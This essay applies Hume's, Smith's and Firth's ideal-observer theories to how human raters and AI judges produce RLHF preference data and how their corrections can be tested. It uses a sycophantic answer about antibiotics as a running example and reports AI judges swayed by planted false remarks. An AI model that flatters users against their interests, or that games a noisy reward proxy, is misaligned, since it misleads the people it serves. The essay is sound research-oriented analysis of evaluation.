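# Whether human raters and AI judges can approximate a corrected evaluative standpoint

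## What is a corrected evaluative standpoint, and where do raters and AI judges come in?

A corrected evaluative standpoint is the position a person judges from once free of ignorance, partiality, haste and inattention. The idea comes from moral philosophy and aesthetics, where writers since the eighteenth century have used it to explain how someone's approval of a thing can be mistaken. It now matters for the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train these models partly on evaluators' verdicts about which of two answers is better. The evaluators include raters, who are people whose verdicts developers use to train or test a model, as well as ordinary users and AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers in a rater's place. This training pushes a model towards whatever its evaluators approve of,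 including answers they approve of by mistake.

For example, a rater might compare two answers to a user who has a cold and plans to kill the virus with antibiotics left over from last winter. She asks what time of day is best to take them. The first answer praises her for looking after herself and recommends the morning, with food. The second explains that antibiotics act on bacteria while colds come from viruses, so the pills will not shorten her cold and may upset her stomach. The rater has a minute or two to pick the better answer. He half believes that antibiotics help with colds and finds the praise pleasant to read, so he picks the first answer. That answer is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when correction or qualification is called for.

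The rater has made a factual mistake about antibiotics. It is harder to say whether his verdict is also mistaken, because "this answer is better" is not a medical claim. If it only means that he liked the answer more, it is true. Calling it wrong requires a standard other than his actual preference, and the corrected standpoint offers one. His verdict is wrong if he would have chosen the other answer had he known the pharmacology, pictured what the pills would do for the woman and taken his time.

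### Hume's general point of view and the true judge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume faced a version of this difficulty in ethics in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that moral approval is a feeling that arises through sympathy with the people whom a person's character helps or harms. Sympathy weakens with distance, so people feel more for acquaintances than for strangers and more for compatriots than for foreigners. If approval comes from sympathy, it should weaken with distance too, yet people give the same approval to the same qualities in China as in England.

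Hume's answer was that people correct for their own position, much as they do with the senses. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful, because everyone knows how it would look from nearby. In morals, people likewise "fix on some steady and general points of view" and judge from there. A diligent servant may stir warmer feelings in his master than Marcus Brutus, whom the master knows only from history. But the master does not rank the servant's character higher, since he knows that he would feel more for Brutus if Brutus were equally near. A judge who takes the general point of view considers how a person's character affects the people who deal with that person, and ignores his own stake and whether those people are his friends. Hume also gave a practical reason for the habit. Each person's position is different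 and keeps changing, so people who judged only from their own could hardly discuss anyone's merits.

He thought the correction was incomplete. Experience teaches people to correct their sentiments, he wrote, or at least their language where the sentiments don't change, and he called such corrections "not altogether efficacious". A person can therefore state the corrected verdict while still feeling the uncorrected one. That might be good enough for training a language model, since the developer records the rater's choice and not his feelings. But a rater who corrects only his language has to know what verdict he would reach from the general point of view, and the rater in the antibiotics case does not.

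What he lacks is closer to the subject of Hume's later essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume begins with the sceptic's claim that every sentiment is right, even a thousand different ones about the same poem, because a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. He replies that nobody believes this in practice, since everyone would find it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton. He again uses the senses as his model. A man with a fever does not insist on his own palate as the test of flavours, and people take an object's true colour to be the one it shows in daylight to a healthy eye, even if they also hold that colour exists only in the mind. A standard of this sort requires the observer to be in a sound condition, but it can hold even if beauty is not a property of the object.

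The sound condition in criticism has five marks, and a critic who has all five is a true judge:

- Good sense is the ability to see how the parts of a work hang together and how well the work serves its purpose, which for oratory is to persuade and for history to instruct.
- Delicacy is the power to detect every ingredient of a mixture, however faint. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine; one notices a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.
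- Practice means long acquaintance with the kind of thing under judgement, and more than one reading of the particular piece, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" spoils the first.
- Comparison means knowing better and worse examples. A critic without it admires what is merely showy.
- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship or enmity towards the author and taking up the point of view that the work requires. A foreigner who judges a speech has to put himself in the place of the audience for which the orator wrote it.

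For Hume, true judges are rare, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He thinks that whether a given critic is a true judge is a question of fact, which people settle with ordinary evidence. Some readers call this circular, since one may need to know which works are good before one can identify the good judges. Hume's five marks of a true judge fit the rater's job fairly well. An answer about medicine is meant to inform, so a rater with good sense counts a false premise as a failure, however kind the prose. The rater needs delicacy to notice that premise in a warm paragraph. The task lets the rater compare the two answers with each other, but doesn't show how either compares with the best answer a doctor could write.

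According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume rejects realism about values, but he is not a relativist either, since he wrote his essay to argue that some judgements of taste are superior to others. A critic who calls a piece of music beautiful must mean more than that he enjoyed it, because otherwise his verdict would leave open whether the music could please anyone else.

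### Smith's spectator and Firth's ideal observer

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), explained how an ordinary person could reach such a position. *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, by the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, reconstructs the process. People in society constantly judge one another, and each learns to see his own conduct through other people's eyes. In time he notices that the spectators around him are often ill-informed or have something to gain. He wants to deserve praise as well as receive it, so he stops relying on them and imagines a fair and well-informed bystander with no particular tie to anyone involved. When his interests conflict with a neighbour's, he judges both as this bystander would. Smith called the bystander the impartial spectator.

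Ben-Moshe separates two stages that Smith treated as one. A societal spectator corrects misinformation and selfishness but may keep his society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, he might weigh the interests of "all concerned" impartially but include only slaveholders among them. A universal spectator counts everyone an action affects, so he can condemn the society's own standards. Any group of raters could likewise correct one another's individual errors and still share one that none of them notices.

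In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known modern form. On his analysis, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. He called the analysis absolutist, meaning that an ethical statement contains no hidden reference to the speaker and keeps the same meaning whoever makes it (Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). The observer is imaginary and has six traits.

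| Trait | What it requires | How a rater might fall short in the antibiotics case |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience about non-ethical facts | Knowing every fact except facts about what is right or good | He does not know that antibiotics leave viruses unharmed |
| Omnipercipience | Picturing those facts, and the consequences of possible acts, as vividly as if they were present | He knows about side effects but gives them no thought |
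| Disinterest | Having no interests tied to particular people, oneself included | He wants his employer's model to win |
| Dispassion | Having no emotions aimed at particular people as such, for example jealousy or personal hatred | He dislikes the user and enjoys seeing her corrected |
| Consistency | Reacting in the same way to the same act every time | He would choose differently if the answers changed places on the screen |
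| Normality | Having an ordinary human psychology in all other respects | He does not fall short here, though an AI judge might |

The restriction to non-ethical facts keeps the definition from being circular. If the observer's knowledge included knowledge of right and wrong, "right" would mean "approved by someone who knows what is right". Ben-Moshe makes the general point that we can't define favourable conditions as those in which evaluators get the right result. The entry under dispassion shows that a rater can agree with the ideal observer without any improvement in his standpoint, as when he picks the correction out of dislike for the user.

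Philosophers disagree about which traits the observer should have. Firth left out love and compassion because he doubted that they make someone a better judge, even if they make someone a better person. He thought that whatever they contribute to judgement comes from the knowledge and disinterest that go with them. Campbell disagrees and describes an observer who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise as simple as possible. The dispute may change little in the antibiotics case, since an observer with normal human feelings who vividly pictures a sick woman taking useless pills will presumably want someone to tell her they won't help. It would matter more where honesty conflicts with the user's comfort.

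Richard Brandt, another American philosopher of the period, summed up the theory in a form that matches the rater's task: x is better than y if anyone who is fully informed and vividly imaginative about both, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer x.

Firth accepted that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe regards this as a fault because it makes it unclear how anyone could learn what such a being approves of, or why its approval should move a human being. He prefers Smith's spectator, whom people can build from their own experience of judging and being judged. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, argues on Firth's side that the theory states what rightness consists in and does not require anyone to deliberate by imitating omniscience, just as predicting what a bat will do does not require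 having echolocation. On this view, people come closer to the observer's standpoint as they gain relevant knowledge and become aware of their biases, and they may use any method that helps, including talking with others who can see prejudices they cannot see in themselves.

If Kawall is right, it makes sense to ask whether a rater has come nearer to a standpoint that no rater will ever reach. But he acknowledges that in complex cases where people lack some crucial piece of knowledge, their judgements will go wrong. A rater can look up antibiotics in a minute, but developers also ask raters to judge answers about things they can't look up that quickly, such as a forty-page proof or an unfamiliar body of tax law.

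### Why the standard attracts people who deny independent values

Moral realists hold that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitude toward them. Anti-realists deny this, and many say that value depends in some way on evaluators' responses. Those who say this must explain how an evaluator can be wrong. If people's actual approval makes a thing good, then a person who approves of something cannot be wrong about it, and neither can a whole society that approves of slavery.

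The ideal observer gives them a way out. On Ben-Moshe's account, the standard is set by the responses evaluators would have under specified conditions. Actual evaluators, even all of them, may fail to meet those conditions, and then their responses carry no authority. Kawall stresses that an act is right because the observer would approve of it, and that the observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. Campbell gives the general schema: x is morally valuable if and only if, and because, x elicits response R from agent S. Most of the debate among the theory's supporters is about who S should be.

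In the antibiotics case, the rater's error is the difference between the approval he gave and the one he would give if corrected. We can describe that difference with facts about drugs and his psychology, without any further fact about goodness. Brandt, whose list of the theory's merits Kawall reproduces, thought the theory also explains why people seek advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why they disown their earlier opinions once they see that these came from self-interest or ignorance.

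The idealisation can look arbitrary, because someone who thinks that value comes from human attitudes needs a reason to defer to attitudes that no human being has. Ben-Moshe lists this among the main challenges to the theory. Smith's psychology at least suggests a reply, since people who want to deserve approval already value uninformed approval less than informed approval.

Realists can use the corrected standpoint too, by treating the responses of well-placed evaluators as evidence of what is good, whereas anti-realists think those responses are what make something good. On either view, it is better to train a model on the verdicts of a rater who knows what antibiotics do than one who doesn't, and we can ask whether a given practice improves raters' verdicts without first settling which view is right.

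### How verdicts train a model

Developers collect comparisons because judging answers is easier than writing them. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert points out that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The standard method for using such comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps.

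1. A developer gives a prompt to a language model that can already follow instructions, and draws two answers from it.
2. A rater, working from written guidelines, chooses between the answers. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, but in practice almost every developer reduces the verdict to one chosen and one rejected answer.
3. The developer uses a large number of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer as input and gives a single number as output, and the training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.
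4. The language model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Raters need not see any of these answers.

The third step rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

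The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose A, the flattering answer about antibiotics, over B, the correction. If this pair were the only data, the best-fitting gap would be ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85 in favour of A. Now suppose that the same 100 people learn the pharmacology and read both answers twice, and only 20 still choose A. The gap becomes ln(0.20/0.80), or about −1.39, and the training in step 4 pushes the language model toward the correction instead.

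The formula describes how actual raters choose, with no term for how they would choose if they were better placed. The fitted scores are the same whether the 30 dissenters knew more medicine than the rest or clicked at random. Hume wanted people to judge from one steady position, but a reward model fitted to raw verdicts averages over whatever positions the raters happened to occupy. Lambert raises a similar worry from economics. The theorem that allows one number to represent a person's preferences assumes, among other things, that those preferences are transitive, so someone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. He thinks RLHF data satisfy almost none of the theorem's assumptions, because raters' preferences drift while they work and depend on how the interface frames the choice. He calls the reward model a noisy proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in that can diverge from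 what the developer wants, and warns that biases in the data pass directly into the trained model.

An AI judge takes the human rater's place at step 2. The developer gives a language model the prompt and both answers, often with a constitution, which is a written list of principles for evaluating them, and records the model's choice. Steps 3 and 4 can then proceed as before, although some developers skip the reward model and use the judge's scores directly. The judge produces the verdicts that a reward model predicts.

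Other practices keep the raters and try to improve their judgments, and most of these have a counterpart in the older literature. Developers write guidelines that ask raters to be impartial. They also pool many raters' verdicts, which resembles the joint verdict of Hume's true judges, except that Hume would have pooled only the verdicts of qualified people. Researchers have let raters deliberate before choosing and have shown them AI-written critiques of an answer's flaws. Hume would have seen some promise in the critiques, because he observed that many people with a faint perception of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out.

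Any of these practices may change the verdicts, for either of two reasons. Suppose one of them reduces the share of evaluators who choose the flattering answer from 70% to 20%. The evaluators may have moved towards the corrected standpoint, because they now know what antibiotics do and give the user's health its due weight. Or they may have acquired a substitute bias, a new systematic error that the practice introduced, such as a habit of preferring whichever answer contradicts the user. For this one pair, the reward model learns the same gap of −1.39 in both cases. The difference appears later, when a model trained on the biased verdicts tells a user who is right about her medicine that she is wrong.

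## How could one tell a corrected evaluator from a differently biased one?

Nobody can ask the ideal observer which answer about antibiotics is better, so a developer who changes how raters work has to look for indirect signs that the change helped. Besides verdicts on the antibiotics pair, the developer needs verdicts on pairs in which the user is right about her medicine.

Five tests can help by checking whether an evaluator answers checkable questions accurately, gives the same verdict when an irrelevant feature changes, responds when a relevant feature changes, keeps its verdict after learning more, and improves on biases that the practice did not target. A badly biased evaluator can pass any one of these tests, so they work best together.

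### Accuracy, with both kinds of error counted

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers to users who state a belief about medicine. In each pair, one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees with her. Pharmacists check the beliefs and find that 50 are right and 50 are wrong. Raters judge the pairs once without special instructions, and again after the developer tells them to be critical.

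| Raters | Flattering errors (50 pairs, user wrong) | Needless corrections (50 pairs, user right) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Told to be critical | 8 | 22 | 30 |

Total errors rise from 25 to 30 even though flattery falls by more than half, so a developer who counted only flattery would mistake the instruction for a success. Errors rise because the raters have swapped a bias against correcting users for a bias towards it. They should choose the correcting answer in 50 pairs, but they chose it in 35 before the instruction and choose it in 64 after it. They have also become worse at telling the two kinds of user apart. Before the instruction, they favoured correcting 60% of the mistaken users and 10% of the others, a difference of 50 points. Now they favour correcting 84% and 44%, a difference of 40.

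The total number of errors can also be misleading, because it depends on how many pairs involve a mistaken user. If users were wrong in 80 of the 100 pairs and the raters' error rates stayed the same, the uncorrected raters would make 34 errors and the critical ones about 22, so the instruction would look like an improvement. The totals would be equal if users were wrong in about 59 of the 100 pairs. A developer should therefore report the two error rates separately.

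*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI judges. Let q₁ be the probability that a judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a system answers correctly a fraction θ of the time, the judge will on average call this fraction of its answers correct:

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7), a system that is right half the time scores 60%, while one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The same judge overrates the weaker system and underrates the stronger one. Anyone who knows both probabilities can calculate the system's true accuracy, θ, from its score. That corrects the overall score but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it is little help to a developer who wants to train on those verdicts.

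Real judges differ in the direction of their errors as well as the number. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether a software agent has finished a computer task. Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude-Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes. The paper recommends correcting leniency first, which makes sense given the ratio, but a developer who does so needs to keep counting wrongful rejections.

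Measuring accuracy alone can also hide a large change in the judges' bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for an AI judge and found that accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But the judges were stricter with a long, detailed prompt, which had a leniency rate of 52.4%, compared with 81.3% for the basic prompt.

### Stability and sensitivity

The simplest stability test is to show a rater the same pair of answers twice, with their order swapped. If the verdict changes, their order influenced it. A tester can also pad one answer with a sentence that repeats an earlier one and see whether the verdict changes. Neither test needs an answer key, but a rater who always prefers the answer that offers a correction passes both.

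Changing the user's stated view while keeping the answers the same can expose a rater who favors or opposes whatever the user believes. Suppose the user writes in one version that she thinks antibiotics will help her cold, and in another that she doubts it. Both times, the rater chooses between an answer that the pills will help and an answer that they won't. A flatterer picks whichever answer matches her opinion, while a contrarian picks the other. A rater who knows the pharmacology chooses the answer that they won't help in both versions.

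*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) ran a test of this kind on AI judges that grade the work of AI agents. The researchers inserted a remark that contradicted the judge's original verdict and counted how often a correct verdict became wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, false remarks that the agent had done badly overturned 28% of correct verdicts, while false remarks that it had done well overturned 5%. Negative remarks also overturned a larger share on three other datasets (61% against 34% on one of them). Praise overturned a larger share only on SWE-Bench Verified (36% against 21%), where most of the work was good. Testing only for susceptibility to praise on Terminal-Bench would therefore have made the judges look robust, even though false criticism often changed their correct verdicts.

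Stable judgments don't show that an evaluator has been corrected, since an evaluator who ignores everything is also stable. Hume thought the way to test a palate was with "a mixture of small ingredients" rather than strong flavours. A tester can similarly plant one small defect, such as a wrong dose, in an otherwise good answer. She can also change the question so that a different answer becomes the better one. Suppose the woman now has a bacterial throat infection, and her doctor prescribed the pills yesterday. Advice to take them in the morning with food is now sound, and an answer telling her that they won't work is false. A rater who has learned what antibiotics do will switch to the first answer, but one who has learned to prefer answers that contradict the user will still choose the second.

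*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI judges that failed on sensitivity when they assessed computer code. They gave too much credit for conventional names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that matter only when the program runs. In one case a judge gave 4 out of 5 where a human gave 2. Making the judges stricter overall would not fix this, because they were also harsh about the wrong things. One failed an agent for not flagging a fragment of punctuation. In another case, a judge failed an agent that had correctly found a contract clause invalid, because the agent's reason differed from the one in the reference answer.

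### Retention and transfer

Hume observed that some beauty is "florid and superficial" and pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. Some answers please raters in the same way, and a developer can look for them by giving raters more information and asking them to choose again. In the antibiotics case, the raters might read a pharmacist's note. If a practice has brought them nearer to the corrected standpoint, the note should change fewer of their verdicts, because they have already considered more of what it contains. In a hypothetical case, the note might change 30 of 100 verdicts without the practice and 10 with it.

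A low number could also mean that the raters are stubborn. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out that people who refuse to consider other views are almost certain to keep their own mistakes. The tester therefore needs to include some pairs that the raters first judged wrongly, to check whether they change those verdicts.

The timing of new information matters with an AI judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that a judge that has to give its score before its reasons will make up reasons to fit the score, so a fresh run that includes the new information is a fairer test than asking the judge to reconsider. More reasoning does not replace the information, at least in the designs that *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared, where the reasoning-effort setting affected neither accuracy nor leniency. The judges also disagreed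 with one another, with leniency on one class of items ranging from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Evidently two judges can each reach a settled verdict and still disagree.

To test transfer, a developer might teach raters to notice flattery and then measure whether they have also become less impressed by length or a confident tone. Raters who learned to ask what an answer will do for the user should improve on all three, while those who learned to mark down praise should improve only on flattery. A narrow gain can still be real, since a lesson in pharmacology improves verdicts about antibiotics and there is no reason to expect it to reduce a preference for long answers. It is more worrying when a bias the training didn't target grows, as needless correction did in the worked example.

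The table matches the traits of Firth's ideal observer with practices that developers and researchers use, or could use, to supply them. It leaves out transfer, which applies to every row.

| Trait | Practice meant to supply it | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience about non-ethical facts | AI-written critiques; expert raters | Accuracy: both error rates fall on pairs that experts have checked |
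| Omnipercipience | Deliberation; more time per pair | Retention: raters keep their verdict after reading in detail what happened to the user |
| Disinterest | Instructions to be impartial; hiding which company made the model | Stability: the verdict stays the same when the company names change places |
| Dispassion | Instructions to be impartial; an AI judge in place of a rater | Stability: the verdict stays the same when a likeable user becomes a rude one with the same question |
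| Consistency | Pooling; an AI judge with a constitution | Stability: the verdict stays the same on a second showing in the opposite order |
| Normality | Keeping human raters, or checking AI judges against them | Sensitivity: the verdict changes when an accurate answer becomes cruel |

An evaluator can pass the test in one row and still have serious faults in another. For instance, an AI judge that always picks the shorter answer is perfectly consistent and has no stake in which company wins.

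### The circularity charge and Kivy's reply

Someone has to decide what counts as an error or an irrelevant feature before any of these tests can begin. If a developer leaves that decision to its best raters, and picks them because they agreed with earlier raters' reference verdicts, the tests might measure only how well new raters match old ones.

Critics have long brought a similar charge against Hume, who asked of his true judges, "By what marks are they to be known?" *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) quotes a version that the philosopher Peter Kivy set out in 1967. In this version, good works of art are those that good critics approve of, good critics are those who have the five qualities Hume listed, and critics with those qualities are those who approve of good works.

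Kivy replied that only practice and comparison require someone to have already identified good works. One can recognise good sense, freedom from prejudice and delicacy without knowing which works are good. Windsor accepts this for good sense and freedom from prejudice, because both concern reasoning, which people can check against facts. For example, they can find out whether a critic misunderstood a play's plot or is a friend of its author.

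In Hume's story of the two wine tasters, the key on its leather thong proved that the men had really tasted iron and leather, but not that iron and leather make a wine worse. Kivy suggested that delicate taste tends to go with general emotional sensitivity, which one could observe separately. Windsor disagrees, because Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for people who feel things too strongly, which suggests that such people don't already have delicate taste. Windsor relies instead on the test of time. Some works have pleased people in many countries over many centuries, whether or not those people were true judges. Critics can draw general rules from these works and use them to confirm a judgment, as the key does in Hume's story. Windsor concedes that the test is imperfect, since Caravaggio fell out of favour in the seventeenth century and did not recover until the twentieth.

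Kwok (2014), in *Reading Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, objects to how Kivy set up the circle. On Kwok's reading, Hume's essay doesn't define good art, and the five qualities are ones that experience has shown to improve people's judgement, so the list may be incomplete. This reading suits raters well, because a developer can test which qualities improve verdicts on questions with known answers, and may discover some that Hume left out.

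Kivy's reply applies to much of a rater's job. A developer can quiz raters on what antibiotics do, record whether they opened both answers, and swap the company names without first deciding which answer is better. Even delicacy is easy to check when the answers are factual. A tester who plants a wrong dose knows it is there, and hardly anyone disputes that a wrong dose makes medical advice worse. With style, the tester is in the same position as the wine tasters' audience. She can show that a rater notices a cliché, but not that the cliché makes the answer worse, and recent chatbot answers are too new to have faced the test of time.

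Moral questions are harder still. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Sherman criticises, argues that on controversial moral questions there is no uncontroversial "independent check" on who is right. But she grants that abolitionists had good reason to distrust opponents who had money in the slave trade. Sherman notes that the support for this is indirect: nobody can measure how far money distorts moral views, but it distorts other views that people can check.

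Sherman proposes three conditions under which one side of a moral dispute may claim to be better placed to judge it. Most people with an opinion on the matter agree that what this side has is an advantage, those who lack it would probably agree if they thought about it, and there is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed. Having read both answers before comparing them is an advantage that meets all three conditions. Few people would deny that it helps, a rater who skipped one answer would probably admit that it matters, and being paid per task would explain why he rushed. A degree in ethics may not qualify, because McGrath can reply that growing up among virtuous people is an equally plausible form of moral training. A developer can use conditions like these to discount some raters' verdicts on moral questions, but they don't show that the remaining raters are right.

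### Questions with no answer key

Suppose a user asks for a letter of condolence, and raters compare a plain letter with an ornate one. Both are accurate about the man who died, and no fact settles which is better, so the accuracy test doesn't help. The count that exposed the substitute bias in the worked example doesn't help either, because nobody can say how many such pairs the ornate letter should win.

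Essay marking has the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 AI judges with human markers. On essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge marked 30 points above the humans and the harshest 189 points below. Correlations do not reveal these differences, because a judge that takes 189 points off every essay still ranks them correctly. A constant deduction would also do no harm in training on pairs, because it would cancel out of the Bradley-Terry gap, but an exploratory analysis in the same paper found that severity varied with the quality of the essay. The study shows that the judges and the humans apply different standards, but it can't show whose standard is right.

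The stability test remains the most reliable, at least for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the order in which the letters appear. Length is less clearly irrelevant, because a longer letter may be more consoling. The user's stated view may also be relevant. If she says she likes ornate prose, a rater who picks the ornate letter for that reason isn't flattering her. The sensitivity test still works for gross faults, such as a joke about the death, but not for finer ones whose importance is disputed. The transfer test works only for biases that one of the other tests can detect.

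A tester can still measure retention, but it is no longer clear that a rater who changes his mind has corrected a mistake. Hume remarks that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he considers none of these preferences an error. *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'* (Winegar 2011) explains that nothing can decide between true judges who differ in this way, because their agreement is what sets the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Hume therefore needs a way to tell blameless differences from prejudices. A developer whose raters disagree about condolence letters needs to make the same distinction.

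Choosing raters for the letters by how well they do on medical pairs is a reasonable way to find careful readers, whom both tasks require. But skill at spotting a wrong dose is no evidence that a rater knows what would comfort a widow.

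## What do raters' verdicts contain before any correction?

A developer who sets out to improve raters usually pictures someone like the man with the antibiotics question, who has made a wrong judgement. Another rater might have no judgement and pick the flattering answer only because he had to click on something. He would have no bias to remove, and next week he might pick the correction without any training. It therefore helps to know whether uncorrected raters would give the same verdict twice, and whether their verdicts lean towards flattery.

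### Is there a stable judgement to correct?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have put great effort into combining raters' verdicts and very little into checking whether those verdicts express preferences. Survey researchers have worried about this for sixty years. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later showed that people also build preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices about the same treatment.

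Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In each, one person scores the same answer more than once.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but the task demands an answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
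| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and a different one next time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The task confused the rater, or he did not read carefully | An answer that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may not have settled | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

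The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the counts describe how scores go wrong when they do and don't imply that only one verdict in 44 is genuine. Whether a case belongs in the first or second row also depends on the content being scored. Erratic scores for a greeting count as non-attitudes because nobody could plausibly have a view about it, whereas erratic scores for the Kanye West answer count as constructed because there are several reasonable ways to look at it.

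Ghafouri and colleagues collected 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges from PRISM, with both exchanges in each pair scored by the same person. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs, about one in five. For the median rater, 56% of pairs differed by that much, which implies that people with many near-identical pairs were more consistent than people with few.

A second check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and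 suppressing the automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that followed the wording. It may also be ignorance. A rater who doesn't know that boron slows a nuclear reaction could take the second request for ordinary engineering. That mistake is easy to correct, because a sentence explaining what boron does would probably bring both ratings close to 100.

The inconsistency did not average out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographics, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened these raters out in advance.

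The remaining raters may still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on filtered or reweighted verdicts would be any better. A filter for consistency could also favour severe raters automatically, because a rater who gives nearly every request 100 has little room to be inconsistent. This may explain part of the pattern. The filter also wouldn't catch a rater who consistently misreads the task, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and so chooses the flattering answer about antibiotics every time.

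In theory, a rater can reach the corrected standpoint even without an initial preference. A rater with no view about the antibiotics answers could form one by reading a pharmacist's note. With the reply to "Hello", there is probably nothing to learn, and the ideal observer might be indifferent too. The right verdict would then be a tie, which raters cannot record if they have to choose one of the two answers.

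Scores out of 100 may make people look less consistent than they are, and developers mostly train on choices between two answers instead. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. Ten people is a small sample, but they were judging answers to their own questions, so they can hardly have misunderstood what the user wanted.

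A 68% agreement rate between first and repeat verdicts could arise in two quite different ways. Raters may have mildly preferred one answer in each pair and chosen it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Or they may have had firm views on 36% of the pairs and chosen at random on the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). In the first case, every verdict carries some information, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on such weak preferences. In the second, nearly two-thirds of the verdicts carry none. Several repeats of each pair could distinguish the two cases, but a single repeat can't.

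Random choices do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose 80 of 100 raters would choose the correction about antibiotics, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39 in its favour. If half of the raters click at random instead, about 65 will choose it, and the gap shrinks to 0.62 but still favours the correction.

Errors that all push in the same direction are more serious, and raters' working conditions might produce some. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain, for example from working on prompts about abuse or suicide, come to favour answers that comfort immediately and validate unconditionally. If a fraction f of verdicts comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the average chance rises by fδ, however many raters there are. With f = 0.2 and δ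 = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, a gap of 0.12 in log-odds.

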